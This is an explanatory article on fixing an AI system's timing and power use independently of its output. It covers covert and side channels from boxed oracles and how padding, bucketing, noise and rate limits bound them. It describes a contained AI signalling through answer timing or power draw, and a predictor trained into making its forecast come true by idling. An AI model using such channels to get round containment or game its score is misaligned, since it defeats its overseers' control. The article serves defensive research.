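# Fixing an AI System's Timing and Resource Use Independently of Its Output

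## What a computer reveals besides its answer

A computer that answers a question also takes time, draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and sends network packets at particular moments. These traces usually vary with the work the machine is doing, so a person who measures them can learn something about the computation without seeing the answer. Banks met this problem in the late 1990s, when researchers found a way to extract secrets from a smartcard by analyzing its power draw. The discovery delayed the cards by two or three years, according to Ross Anderson's chapter *Side Channels* in *Security Engineering* (2020). Fixing an AI system's timing and resource use independently of its output means building the hardware and software so that the traces are the same whatever the system computes.

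The idea bears most directly on oracles, which are AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles as a way to use an AI that might be far more intelligent than people without letting it act freely, and concluded that even this narrow role is hard to make safe. The box in the title is the hardware, software and rules meant to stop such a system from affecting or learning about the world except through approved channels. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) assumed a perfect box and worried that an oracle might use its answers to manipulate, bribe or blackmail its readers.

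A perfect box is a large assumption, because it requires that nothing about the computation except the answer affects anything outside. Everything else that outsiders could measure (duration, power, heat, emissions, memory use, network traffic) makes up the computation's signature, and the signature of AI hardware is easy to read. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that does most AI computing. From five seconds of recording, their classifier distinguished training, inference (the running of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered the power supply of a whole building. Their method detected at least 96% of training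 runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator made no attempt to hide them, but the power data were simulated, so the figure is a prediction about real buildings. Both methods identify only the kind of work a machine is doing, and neither result shows that a power meter can recover the text of an answer.

### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is a path by which a system unintentionally reveals information through effects an attacker can observe. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists execution time, memory, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as examples (entry *side channel*). In a covert channel, a sender inside the system uses such a path deliberately. NIST's glossary describes two cooperating entities that transfer information against the system's security policy (entry *covert channel*).

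The same computer can leak information by accident or be made to send it deliberately. Anderson learned to program in 1972 on an IBM 1401 in Glasgow. A radio in the machine room, tuned to the computer's clock frequency, gave a loud whistle that changed with the data. This whistle was a side channel, and some people used it to find bugs in their programs. Then a schoolmate used the same physical effect to send a signal deliberately, writing subroutines of different lengths and calling them in sequence so that the computer played a tune over the radio.

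A defender who measures how much a system leaks by accident still doesn't know how much it could leak on purpose. An accidental leak carries whatever information the system's physical behavior happens to expose, often in a form that is hard to use, but a deliberate sender can choose what to transmit, repeat it, and add error-correcting codes.

Many channels run outward, from the computation to the world. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists radio and light, sound through air, racks and floors, sound in the cooling water, electrical signals in the power lines and the water, and people who carry things out. Other channels run inward, from the world to the computation. Steven Byrnes gives the small example of a race condition, a programming fault in which the result depends on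 which of two operations finishes first, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). Such a fault can leak facts about the physical machine into the model that the machine is computing. The essay *Side-channels: input versus output* argues that defenders can close the inward channels even if outward ones are all but inevitable.

### A forecast that makes itself true

Side channels and covert channels both involve someone who learns something. But a predictor's computation can also change the world when no one learns anything from it. The following example is invented and uses round numbers.

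A predictor running on computers in a building must forecast that building's average power draw over the next hour. The building draws 900 kW when the computers idle and 1,000 kW when they run at full load. If they run at full load for a fraction *u* of the hour and idle for the rest, the average is 900 + 100*u* kW. The forecast stays in a sealed envelope until the hour ends, when a clerk scores it against the meter.

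If the predictor forecasts 900 kW and then idles, the forecast comes true. The same happens if it forecasts 1,000 kW and computes at full power for the hour, or forecasts 950 kW and computes at full power for half of it. This happens without anyone reading the forecast in the meantime or watching the power supply for a message, because the computation itself changes the meter reading used to score the forecast.

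This can happen even if the predictor isn't scheming. Suppose its developers train it by trying small random changes to the program and keeping those that raise the score. Eventually, one change may make the program run longer after high forecasts and stop early after low ones. The score goes up, so the developers keep the change.

A dummy load, a device that only turns electricity into heat, removes the influence. The operators wire one into the building and set it to draw whatever the predictor's computers leave unused, which is 100(1 − *u*) kW. The total is then 900 + 100*u* + 100(1 − *u*) = 1,000 kW for every value of *u*, so only one forecast can be right, and the predictor's workload doesn't affect it. The dummy load wastes 100 kW when the predictor is idle and nothing when it runs at full capacity. If the predictor is busy half the time, the waste averages 50 kW, or 438 megawatt-hours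 a year.

The remedy works only for the quantity it holds steady. A dummy load that reacts half a second late leaves a brief change that a fast meter would detect. If the forecast were about the temperature of one server room, a dummy load at the other end of the building would not stop the predictor from making the forecast come true.

Operators of AI data centers already run dummy loads, but they do it to protect the electricity grid. In a large training job, thousands of GPUs compute in step, pause to exchange results, and compute again. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, reports an almost instant drop at each pause, equal to 80% of an Nvidia H100's power, and swings of that size across a whole site can destabilize the grid. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) filled these dips with pointless arithmetic at a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs, as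 they describe in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. The arithmetic, which can draw up to 800 W per GPU, removed the training pulses from the power trace and reduced the training software's performance by less than 3%. That figure excludes the electricity for the dummy work, which would reach about 66 MW if every GPU ran it at full strength.

However, grid stability is a looser standard than secrecy. Meta's dummy program backs off whenever its own instructions start to run slowly, a sign that the real work needs the chip. Its power draw therefore depends on the real work, and a sensitive meter might still detect some of that dependence.

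### Consequences inside and outside the algorithm

The envelope in the example kept the forecast from influencing anyone, as intended, but the computer had an influence by another route. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (Byrnes, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of consequences that a step of a running algorithm can have. Each step has "within-universe" consequences, which stay inside the intended algorithm, as when one step sets a number that a later step uses. These would be the same if the computer ran the program in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A step can also have "4th-wall-breaking" consequences, which pass through the physical world. Examples are the heat from a chip and the reading on the building's meter.

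Every computer draws power, so physical consequences are unavoidable. Byrnes wants to rule out a system in which some step becomes more likely *because of* its anticipated effects in the outside world. "Anticipated" is broad enough here to cover a robot that once moved an arm at random, received a reward and now moves the arm more often, even if its program makes no explicit prediction. It also covers the building predictor once training has reinforced its habit of idling after low forecasts.

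Restricting the answer does not close this side channel. The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rorke is a careful version of the envelope. Its operators guarantee that they will shut it down before anyone reads an answer that counts toward its reward, so it gains nothing by writing answers that manipulate readers. Byrnes observes that this works only if the prediction has no influence on the world when it is supposed to have none, and raises a side channel as one way it could fail. Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance. In the building, a predictor limited to "900" and "1,000" can still make whichever it picks come true.

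Byrnes suggests removing the incentive by training the system only on data that are already settled. Developers trained the language model GPT-3 this way, by having it predict the next word in text that people had already written. The building's operators could likewise train their predictor on last year's meter readings. Idling now can't change those readings, so a program that idles strategically scores no better than one that doesn't.

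One loophole is that the system might corrupt the stored answer itself, for instance by "row-hammering", which means accessing one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. Byrnes relies on the training method to prevent this. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, works out how each internal number affects the score by following the algorithm's intended operations, which don't include flipping bits in neighboring rows. If the system stumbled on such a trick, training by trial and error would keep it, but backpropagation would be as likely to drop it as to improve it.

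Byrnes states several limits to the argument. One is that data are not safely settled if people have acted on the model's earlier guesses. In his example, traders secretly watch a model's predictions and buy any stock it keeps predicting will rise. Their purchases push the price up, which confirms the predictions, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. New readings from a building where the predictor is already in use could bring back the same kind of loop.

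A commenter on the essay objected that training might produce a system that plans around its effects on the real world because that system is a simple solution to the task, even if training never rewards the planning itself. Byrnes replied that a model unable to plan in the real world should be simpler still and would score just as well. The commenter thought that the skills needed for prediction may already include the ability to plan this way, and the exchange did not settle the matter. Byrnes calls his claim about what training will produce a low-confidence hunch. The essay's argument is convincing about what training rewards, but it gives much weaker assurance about what a trained system will do. It also does not help an operator whose predictor has to learn from live results.

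### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers had approached the same difficulty decades earlier by assuming that a program was hostile and asking how to close every path by which information could leave it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, called the service, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong results are evidence that the service has computed badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

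Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as the service writing the data to a file in its owner's directory. Two are subtler. The first is the bill, because the owner must receive a copy and the service can encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". If the owner pays for computing resources, the amount of time used can also carry a message.

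The other is the load on the system. By varying how much it computes relative to how often it reads or writes data, the service can slow down or speed up other programs on the same machine, one of which may belong to the owner. The channel is noisy, but Lampson notes that suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero. He called this kind of path a covert channel, meaning any channel not intended for information transfer. The term is now used more narrowly, only for channels with a deliberate sender.

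The simplest defense is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson judged this sufficient but quite impractical, because a program must call the operating system to get memory, disk access and processor time, and any of these calls can leak information. A milder rule lets a confined program call other programs if they are also confined or are trusted. The trusted operating system must then block any leaks through it.

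Lampson proposed masking for the bill and the system load. Under masking, the customer determines everything that the service puts into these channels. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service may refuse the job. The customer also specifies the pattern of load that outsiders will see, and the operating system must enforce it, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk references.

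Those two measures are already padding in the modern sense, and the dummy load in the building is the electrical equivalent of a spurious disk reference. Masking breaks the link between the data and the trace, so it works whether or not anyone is listening. It therefore also works for the building predictor, which has no owner waiting outside for a message.

Lampson conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and that enforcement may take a lot of resources. A customer who can accept some leakage can instead bound the capacity of the covert channels, which takes fewer resources. Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second or per use of the channel, at which information can pass reliably.

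*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the confinement problem to AI, and two works from 2026 seem to disagree about how useful it is there to bound the rate of covert traffic. MIRI's survey, which concerns inspectors trying to detect secret training or stolen models in a data center, favors bounding. It would allow a few kilobits per second of covert traffic because that makes the defenses much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The cost estimates come from a three-week study rather than a built system, but the calculation of the smuggling time is sound.

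*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues, in reply to Lampson, that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record, but a strategic agent can pick out that part. If it can leak only one bit, it can use that bit to reveal, for instance, whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. On this view, a capacity limit protects the customer only if the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the shared understanding to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in that fact.

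The two positions are compatible, since a stolen model is billions of bytes and whether someone defaulted on a loan is a single bit. How tight a bound has to be depends on the smallest message that could do damage. The building predictor needs a very tight bound, because signalling a choice between 900 and 1,000 kW takes only one bit an hour.

### The countermeasures and their price

Most of the measures that engineers and AI researchers have proposed are forms of masking or of bounding:

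- Constant-time execution runs a program so that its duration does not depend on the data it handles. Constant-resource execution extends this to quantities such as memory and power.
- Padding adds delay, dummy work or dummy data until every case looks like the same fixed case.
- Bucketing rounds durations or sizes up to one of a few allowed values.
- Rate limits cap how often or how fast anything may leave the system.
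- Injected noise blurs the signature with random variation.
- Physical shielding weakens emissions with metal enclosures and filters.
- Limits on output bits, as in the low-bandwidth oracle, restrict the answer itself.
- Deterministic execution, in which the same inputs always give exactly the same output, works against inward channels.

Each measure can be judged by how much capacity is left once it is in place (the residual capacity) and by how much it slows the system, raises its cost and reduces its useful answers.

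The answers do not always change together. Suppose the building's operators save money by buying a dummy load of only 60 kW. The total can no longer fall below 960 kW, and the most they can waste drops from 100 kW to 60 kW. The predictor's influence on the meter reading shrinks from 100 kW to 40 kW. But if the meter can distinguish 960 kW from 1,000 kW, the predictor can still make either of two forecasts come true, so the full bit per hour remains.

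## What information theory proves about padding, rounding, noise and rate limits

The undersized dummy load weakened the predictor's influence on the meter without reducing how much the predictor could signal. A channel's capacity depends on how many outcomes an observer can distinguish, how long the sender needs to produce each one, and how much noise there is. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) explains how to calculate it. The same rules give the capacity that remains after most countermeasures, if the channel can be described exactly.

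### Answers that take one of several times

Suppose an oracle answers questions back to back, and its answers differ only in how long they take. A sender inside the oracle can make each answer take *t*₁, *t*₂, …, or *t*ₙ seconds, and an observer measures each duration exactly. Every sequence of durations is then a different message, so the capacity depends on how quickly the number of possible sequences grows with total time.

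Let *N*(*t*) be the number of sequences that last exactly *t* seconds. The final answer in a sequence must have taken one of the allowed times, so

*N*(*t*) = *N*(*t* − *t*₁) + *N*(*t* − *t*₂) + … + *N*(*t* − *t*ₙ).

Over long periods *N*(*t*) grows like 2^(*Ct*), where *C* is the capacity in bits per second. Putting that into the equation and dividing both sides by 2^(*Ct*) leaves Shannon's condition:

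2^(−*Ct*₁) + 2^(−*Ct*₂) + … + 2^(−*Ct*ₙ) = 1.

If answers take 1 or 2 seconds, there are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 possible messages lasting 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds respectively. These are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or 0.694 bits per second. If the operators allow six durations (10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 seconds), the condition gives about 0.099 bits per second. If they allow only one duration, *t*, the condition becomes 2^(−*Ct*) = 1, which holds only when *C* is zero. This proves that padding every answer to one fixed duration closes the timing channel.

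Rounding reduces capacity much less than it reduces the number of possible answer times. If an answer could take any whole number of milliseconds from 10 to 60 seconds, the sender could choose among 50,001 times, and the same condition gives about 1.04 bits per second. Rounding up to one of six values removes more than 99.9% of those choices but cuts the rate only about tenfold, because information grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

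Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, instead write the capacity of a noiseless timing channel as the largest possible value of *H*/*E*(*T*), where *H* is the average information in one answer and *E*(*T*) is its average duration. The sender therefore has to balance the information in each answer against the time it takes. If it used the six times equally often, each answer would carry log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits but take 35 seconds on average, which gives 0.074 bits per second. It does better by favoring short answers. The best mix uses the 10-second answer about half the time and the 60-second answer less than 2% of the time, so that each answer carries 1.89 bits and takes 19 seconds on average.

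A rate limit raises *E*(*T*). Suppose the operators submit one question at the start of each hour and keep the six allowed times. Quick answers no longer save the sender any time, so it uses all six times equally often and sends 2.58 bits an hour. Without the limit it could send about 356 bits an hour. A looser rule, under which answers must be *at least* an hour apart, is much weaker, because the sender can choose the exact moment of release and the observer can read it to the millisecond.

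### Bucketing with and without a deliberate sender

The figures above assume a sender that deliberately picks among the six allowed times, or buckets. Bucketing performs far better against accidental leaks, the kind cryptographers usually study. Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who carefully times a machine's private-key operations may be able to recover the key. In a widely used defense called blinding, the machine disguises each incoming message with a random number before applying the key and removes the disguise afterward, so nobody outside controls the numbers the key operation works on.

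With blinding and *b* buckets, *n* measurements of a fixed secret key reveal at most (*b* − 1)·log₂(*n* + 1) bits. Doychev (2016), in *Tools for the Evaluation and Choice of Countermeasures against Side-Channel Attacks*, credits this bound to Köpf and Dürmuth and builds on it. Each measurement's bucket depends on the fixed key and a fresh random number, so the order of the measurements carries no information about the key, and only the number in each bucket matters. Each bucket's count can take *n* + 1 values, from 0 to *n*, and the last count follows from the others because the counts add up to *n*. There are therefore at most (*n* + 1)^(*b* − 1) possible sets of counts, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the bound.

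With two buckets and 1,000 measurements, the observer learns only how many answers were slow, a number from 0 to 1,000, which is about 10 bits of information. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, tightened the bound and stated it in min-entropy, which measures an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in a single try. A leak of 10 bits multiplies that chance by about 1,000 at most. For a random 128-bit key, the chance rises from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2¹¹⁸, which is still negligible.

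The step about order fails when the sender is deliberate. Such a sender can choose the bucket of each answer, so "fast, slow" and "slow, fast" can be different messages even though their tallies are equal. There are *b*ⁿ possible sequences, so the sender can convey up to *n*·log₂ *b* bits.

| Buckets | Answers observed | Most that a fixed, blinded secret can leak | Most that a deliberate sender can transmit |
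|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 6 | 1,000 | 50 bits | 2,585 bits |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 100 bits | 2,584,963 bits |

The accidental leak grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, while the deliberate one grows in proportion to the number itself. A security proof for a bucketed cryptographic library therefore gives no assurance about a bucketed oracle that might be scheming. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018), which presents an operating system design that blocks timing channels, treats the covert channel as the worst case because its two ends cooperate.

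Bucketing can also leak a secret that nobody inside is deliberately sending. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, construct a program that holds an *n*-bit secret and accepts a number *v* from a visitor. It runs quickly if bit *v* of the secret is 0 and slowly if it is 1, and its written output never changes. Even with only two buckets, each query reveals one bit and the visitor chooses which one, so *n* queries reveal the entire secret. Blinding would have prevented this because the visitor could not have chosen the input.

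The same paper gives a more reassuring example, a program that checks a 128-bit password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. Without bucketing, an attacker can find the password in 128 guesses, because each response time reveals how many leading bits were right. With two buckets, an attacker who makes 2⁶³ guesses has only about an even chance of finding it. Terauchi and Antonopoulos also prove that bucketing works for deterministic programs if the written answers are safe by themselves and the duration does not depend on anything the visitor supplies, though it may depend on the secret. Repeating a query then always returns the same bucket. An oracle normally fails this condition because its thinking time depends on the question.

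Knowing a program's public inputs can also let an attacker separate its secrets into more groups than there are timing buckets. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) illustrates this with a small program that has two buckets. An attacker who doesn't know the public input can separate the secrets into only two groups, but one who can compare how each secret's running time changes across public inputs can separate them into more.

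### Predictive mitigation

Padding to a fixed time requires the operators to know in advance how long the longest run will take. Predictive mitigation starts with a guess and corrects it at a price. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, put a mitigator between the computer and the observer to delay the answers. A simple version works in three steps:

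1. The mitigator sets a schedule, such as one answer every second.
2. If an answer is ready early, the mitigator holds it until its slot.
3. If a slot arrives and no answer is ready, the prediction has failed. The mitigator doubles the interval and begins a new period, called an epoch, with one answer every two seconds. After the next miss it allows one every four seconds, and so on.

Within an epoch, every answer leaves on schedule, so an observer learns nothing new from the departures. Only misses reveal information, and the doubling limits their number. By the time of the *k*th miss, at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*k* − 1) = 2^*k* − 1 seconds have passed, so a period of *T* seconds can contain at most log₂(*T* + 1) misses. Each miss happens at one of at most *T* scheduled moments, or not at all, so it conveys at most log₂(*T* + 1) bits. The total leak is therefore at most the square of log₂(*T*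 + 1).

Over a day this allows 16 misses and about 262 bits. A sender that could choose between 1 and 2 seconds for every answer could transmit about 60,000 bits in the same time. Unlike the bound for blinded secrets, this one holds against a deliberate sender, because it is based on a count of everything the observer could see, regardless of why a slot was missed.

Each signal halves the sender's future speed, so after 16 misses it may answer only once every 18 hours. An honest oracle that meets a few hard questions is slowed in the same way. The operators could let the schedule speed up again after a run of punctual answers, but each recovery would let a dishonest oracle send more signals through new misses. Askarov and colleagues state more generally that mitigators of this class can keep leakage within any chosen bound, with some loss of performance. In the small program from *Quantitative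 Mitigation of Timing Side Channels*, predictive mitigation merged ten distinguishable classes of behavior into four and added 39.9% to the running time.

The simple version assumes that the oracle always has another question waiting. In an interactive service, a slot may be empty only because nobody has asked anything, and the schedule has to account for that. Zhang, Askarov and Myers adapt the method to this setting in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. They note that the time when a system sends a packet can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information, and that an adversary who can influence that time can use it as a covert channel.

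### Noise

Instead of limiting the sender's choices, the operators can blur them. Suppose the sender varies the duration of its answers with a variance of *S*, and the operators add random delays with a variance of *N*. If the noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, each answer can carry up to

½·log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits.

Moskowitz and Kang give the version for a continuous signal, *W*·log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) bits per second, where *W* is the signal's bandwidth and *P* its power. The two versions agree because a signal of bandwidth *W* provides 2*W* independent samples per second.

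At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the random delays spread ten times as widely as the sender's variations, and the signal would be invisible on a graph. The formula still gives a capacity of 0.0072 bits per answer, or about 7,200 bits over a million answers. To keep the total for a million answers below one bit, the noise would have to spread about 850 times as widely as the signal. Normally distributed noise is the defender's best case, because any other noise with the same variance leaves the sender at least as much capacity.

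Noise leaves some capacity because an observer can average repeated signals. If the sender repeats one signal 100 times, the average of the 100 durations has a hundredth of the noise variance, so a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 rises to 1. Error-correcting codes overcome noise more efficiently than repetition. Similarly, *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis* (Kocher, 2005) reports that attackers can extract tiny correlations from power recordings in which noise dominates.

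Where padding is possible, it is usually better than adding noise. Suppose a sender can make each answer one second shorter or one second longer than normal. Padding every answer to the longer time adds one second on average and leaves no capacity. Random delays with ten times the spread of the sender's variation would typically add around ten seconds to each answer, since a delay can't be negative, and would still leave at least 0.0072 bits. Noise is mainly useful for traces that can't be held constant or have no known maximum.

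It also harms honest users, as Moskowitz and Kang show with a database that keeps copies of its records at several levels of secrecy. When a low-level user updates a record, every higher-level copy must agree, and any of them can veto the change. A hostile high-level program can signal 1 by vetoing and 0 by agreeing. Vetoes from other users interfere, because they turn some of its zeros into ones, and the system could add vetoes at random to increase the interference. With 13 other users, their model gives these values:

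| Chance that each user vetoes | Capacity left per attempt | Average attempts before an honest update succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

Some capacity remains even in the last row of the table, where the database is close to useless. The calculation assumes that every attempt takes the same time, but many real covert channels combine noise with symbols that take different amounts of time. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) covers that case separately.

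Their more practical proposal, the pump, uses noise sparingly. It carries messages from a low-security system to a high-security one. The low side needs acknowledgments to confirm that its messages arrived, but if the high side sends them directly, it can signal by varying their timing. The pump therefore stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgment itself, after a random delay based on the high side's recent average response time. When the two sides run at about the same speed, the pump barely reduces performance. The high side can still influence the average, so the pump makes the timing channel slow and noisy but doesn't eliminate it. An oracle that confirms receipt of each question has the same problem, because it can signal through the timing of its confirmations.

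Queues also add random delays, even when no one injects them deliberately. Anantharam and Verdú analyzed this case in *Bits Through Queues* (1996). The sender controls when messages enter the queue, the observer sees when they leave, and the server takes a random time to process each one. If these times follow an exponential distribution, the timing alone can carry up to 0.53 bits per average service time. Such a relay, averaging one second per message, can therefore still leak up to 0.53 bits per second. Among all servers with the same average time, the exponential one leaves the least capacity. A relay that always takes exactly one second leaks more than a random one, because any gap of more than a second between arrivals comes out unchanged.

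### Differential privacy

Some designers use noise to meet a more modest goal, differential privacy, which comes from the statistics of personal data. A program is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of anything an observer might see by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number the designer chooses. For ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so the observer's odds about that record shift by at most about 10%. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) describes how Haeberlen and colleagues applied the idea to running time by adding a random delay before the program returns its output. According to the paper, constant-time execution is overkill for this purpose because it hides every difference between inputs, while differential privacy only needs to hide small ones.

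The size of the delay depends on how much one record can change the running time. If one record can change it by 0.1 seconds and ε is 0.1, the usual method adds noise with a scale of 0.1/0.1 = 1 second. It must also shift the noise so that it is almost never negative. Allowing one failure in a million requires an average delay of about 13 seconds to hide a difference of 0.1 seconds. The method can still add less delay than padding if running times range over hours and no single record changes them much.

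Differentially private traffic shaping does the same for network packets. A shaper collects outgoing data in a buffer and sends a randomized amount at each interval, adding dummy data if the buffer holds too little. Two streams then look almost alike if they differ by no more than a set number of bytes within a set period. The guarantee is weaker for streams that differ by more, so the shaper may hide which of two similar replies a model sent but still reveal whether it sent a one-sentence reply or a book-length one.

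Repeated observation also weakens the guarantee. In the worst case the values of ε add up, so 1,000 observations at ε = 0.1 amount to ε = 100, and the odds could then change by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, which is too weak a limit to give any practical protection. The proof also assumes that one record changes the running time or the traffic by a limited amount. A hostile program can violate this assumption by reading one record and then running for an extra hour, so the theorem applies only if something outside the program enforces the limit.

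### The price of the worst case

Padding every answer to the same fixed time leaves no capacity to send information through timing, so the only reason to use another method is to reduce the slowdown. If the computer sits idle until the fixed time is up, the slowdown factor is the longest running time divided by the average. For answers that take between 0 and 60 seconds, spread evenly, the average is 30 seconds, and padding to 60 doubles it. Rounding each time up to the next multiple of 10 seconds, which gives six possible times, would raise the average only to 35 seconds, an increase of 17%.

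The ratio gets much worse when a few runs are very long. If 99 questions in 100 take 10 seconds and the other takes 1,000, the average is 19.9 seconds and padding makes the service about 50 times slower. Operators could restore most of the throughput by letting the computer work on other questions while a finished answer waits. Each user would still wait 1,000 seconds, and the questions would share the same machine, which reopens the system-load channel on Lampson's list.

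A cutoff that stops every run after 10 seconds nearly eliminates the slowdown, but it leaves one question in a hundred unanswered, and observers can see which ones. If the failures are accidental, they leak an average of about 0.08 bits per question. If the sender chooses which questions to leave unfinished, it can transmit one bit every 10 seconds, or 0.1 bits per second, which is as much as it could send with six allowed durations. A program that always has a provisional answer ready can return it at the deadline, so no answer is visibly missing. The quality of the answer still depends on how far the computation got, so the answer itself carries that information to the reader.

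*A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* identifies a related difficulty for programs that process data sets of varying size. A constant-time program can process only a limited amount of data, so it must either discard part of a large input, which reduces accuracy, or reveal an upper limit on the input's size, which leaks a little information.

Worst-case padding is most attractive where physics or hardware sets a firm, fairly low maximum. In the operating system of Ge and colleagues, a processor core must clear its cache, a small fast memory, whenever it switches between programs that don't trust each other. Clearing takes longer if the previous program changed more data, so that program could signal through the delay. The cache's size limits how long clearing can take, and the system pads every clearing to that maximum. An AI system's reasoning time has no comparable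 natural limit, so its operators have to set one and accept that some reasoning will be cut off.

Allowing a small leak is sometimes the rational choice. Doychev compares two ways of protecting a server's encryption key for a year against an attacker who can take 100 timing measurements per second. One is constant-time code. The other uses two buckets and a longer key to make up for the leak, which the bound limits to 32 bits over the year. With a reference key of 1,024 or 1,536 bits, constant-time code needed less computation. From 2,048 bits upward, the two-bucket version needed less, even though its key had to grow to 2,683 bits to give the same protection. This trade-off requires a key that can be lengthened and a server with nothing inside it deliberately leaking information. An oracle's operators have no similar way to compensate for a bit that has already leaked.

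### Short messages and the old US thresholds

Capacity is a long-run average rate, so a channel with zero capacity can still carry a short, dangerous message. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate the problem with a noiseless channel that slows down as the sender uses it. The first bit takes 1 clock tick, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. After *n* bits the total time is 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1), which tends to zero. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Another of their channels transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero.

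Predictive mitigation is such a channel. Its total leakage grows so slowly that the long-run rate is zero, but the bound derived above still permits 29 bits in the first minute. That would be more than enough to leak the single bit at stake in the loan-default example or the building-predictor example.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a second test, the small message criterion, in which the system's owners specify how long a covert message they can tolerate, how quickly it may get out and how accurately it may arrive. They might accept a ten-bit message that takes a week to get out, but not one that takes a second. These limits can't be derived from a theorem, so the owners have to set them using what they know about their own secrets.

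The capacity of each query sets a minimum on how many queries an attacker needs. *Mirage* (2026) proves such a bound for language-model services that save their intermediate work on recent prompts and reuse it when a new prompt begins with the same words. Reuse makes the reply faster, so an attacker can time replies to test guesses about what another customer typed. Recovering the secret text with almost no errors takes at least *H*/*C* queries, where *H* is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits and *C* is the capacity of one query. A 20-bit secret requires at least 20 queries at one bit each. If noise reduces the capacity to 0.0072 bits per query, the minimum rises to about 2,800 queries, which an automated attacker may be able to send in an afternoon. Without padding, a query could reveal how much of the guess matched, which provides up to 10 bits if there are 1,024 possible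 match lengths.

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, set limits on covert channels in bits per second. It called a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it considered it wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because they were built deep into existing systems and would be expensive to remove. It also said that systems should, wherever possible, be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. Auditing has little effect on performance, and it lets administrators detect a serious leak and respond to it.

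These limits were compromises between secrecy and the cost of 1980s computers, and were not based on the harm a message could do. At 0.099 bits per second, the oracle with six allowed durations falls just below the audit threshold, yet in a day it could transmit about 8,500 bits, enough for roughly 1,000 characters of text. The Orange Book also expressed its limits as "bandwidth", which Moskowitz and Kang criticize as the wrong term. In the formula *W*·log₂(1 + *P*/*N*), bandwidth (*W*) is only one of the quantities that determine capacity.

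### Channels that the theorems leave out

Every result above depends on what the observer is assumed to see. The proof that fixed durations leave zero capacity assumes an observer with only a clock. An observer with a power meter might still learn something, because a computer that finishes early and idles until the deadline may draw less power while it waits. *Mirage* guarantees that timing gives the attacker no advantage over guessing the secret outright, provided the service equalizes its response times ideally. How close a real service comes to that ideal has to be measured.

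According to *Are Your Keys Protected?* by Ben Dov, David and colleagues, none of the accepted definitions of security in cryptography takes running time into account. The paper proposes definitions that do. Under the accepted definitions, a cryptographic scheme can have a correct proof of security and still leak its key to an attacker who measures how long it takes to run.

Proofs about operating systems have a similar gap. Researchers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, contains no covert storage channels, which pass information through stored data. Ge and colleagues note that this proof covers only the parts of the machine that the kernel touches, not hardware state hidden from it. In 2018 they judged that formal methods could not yet prove a realistic system free of all timing channels, and they relied on measurements instead.

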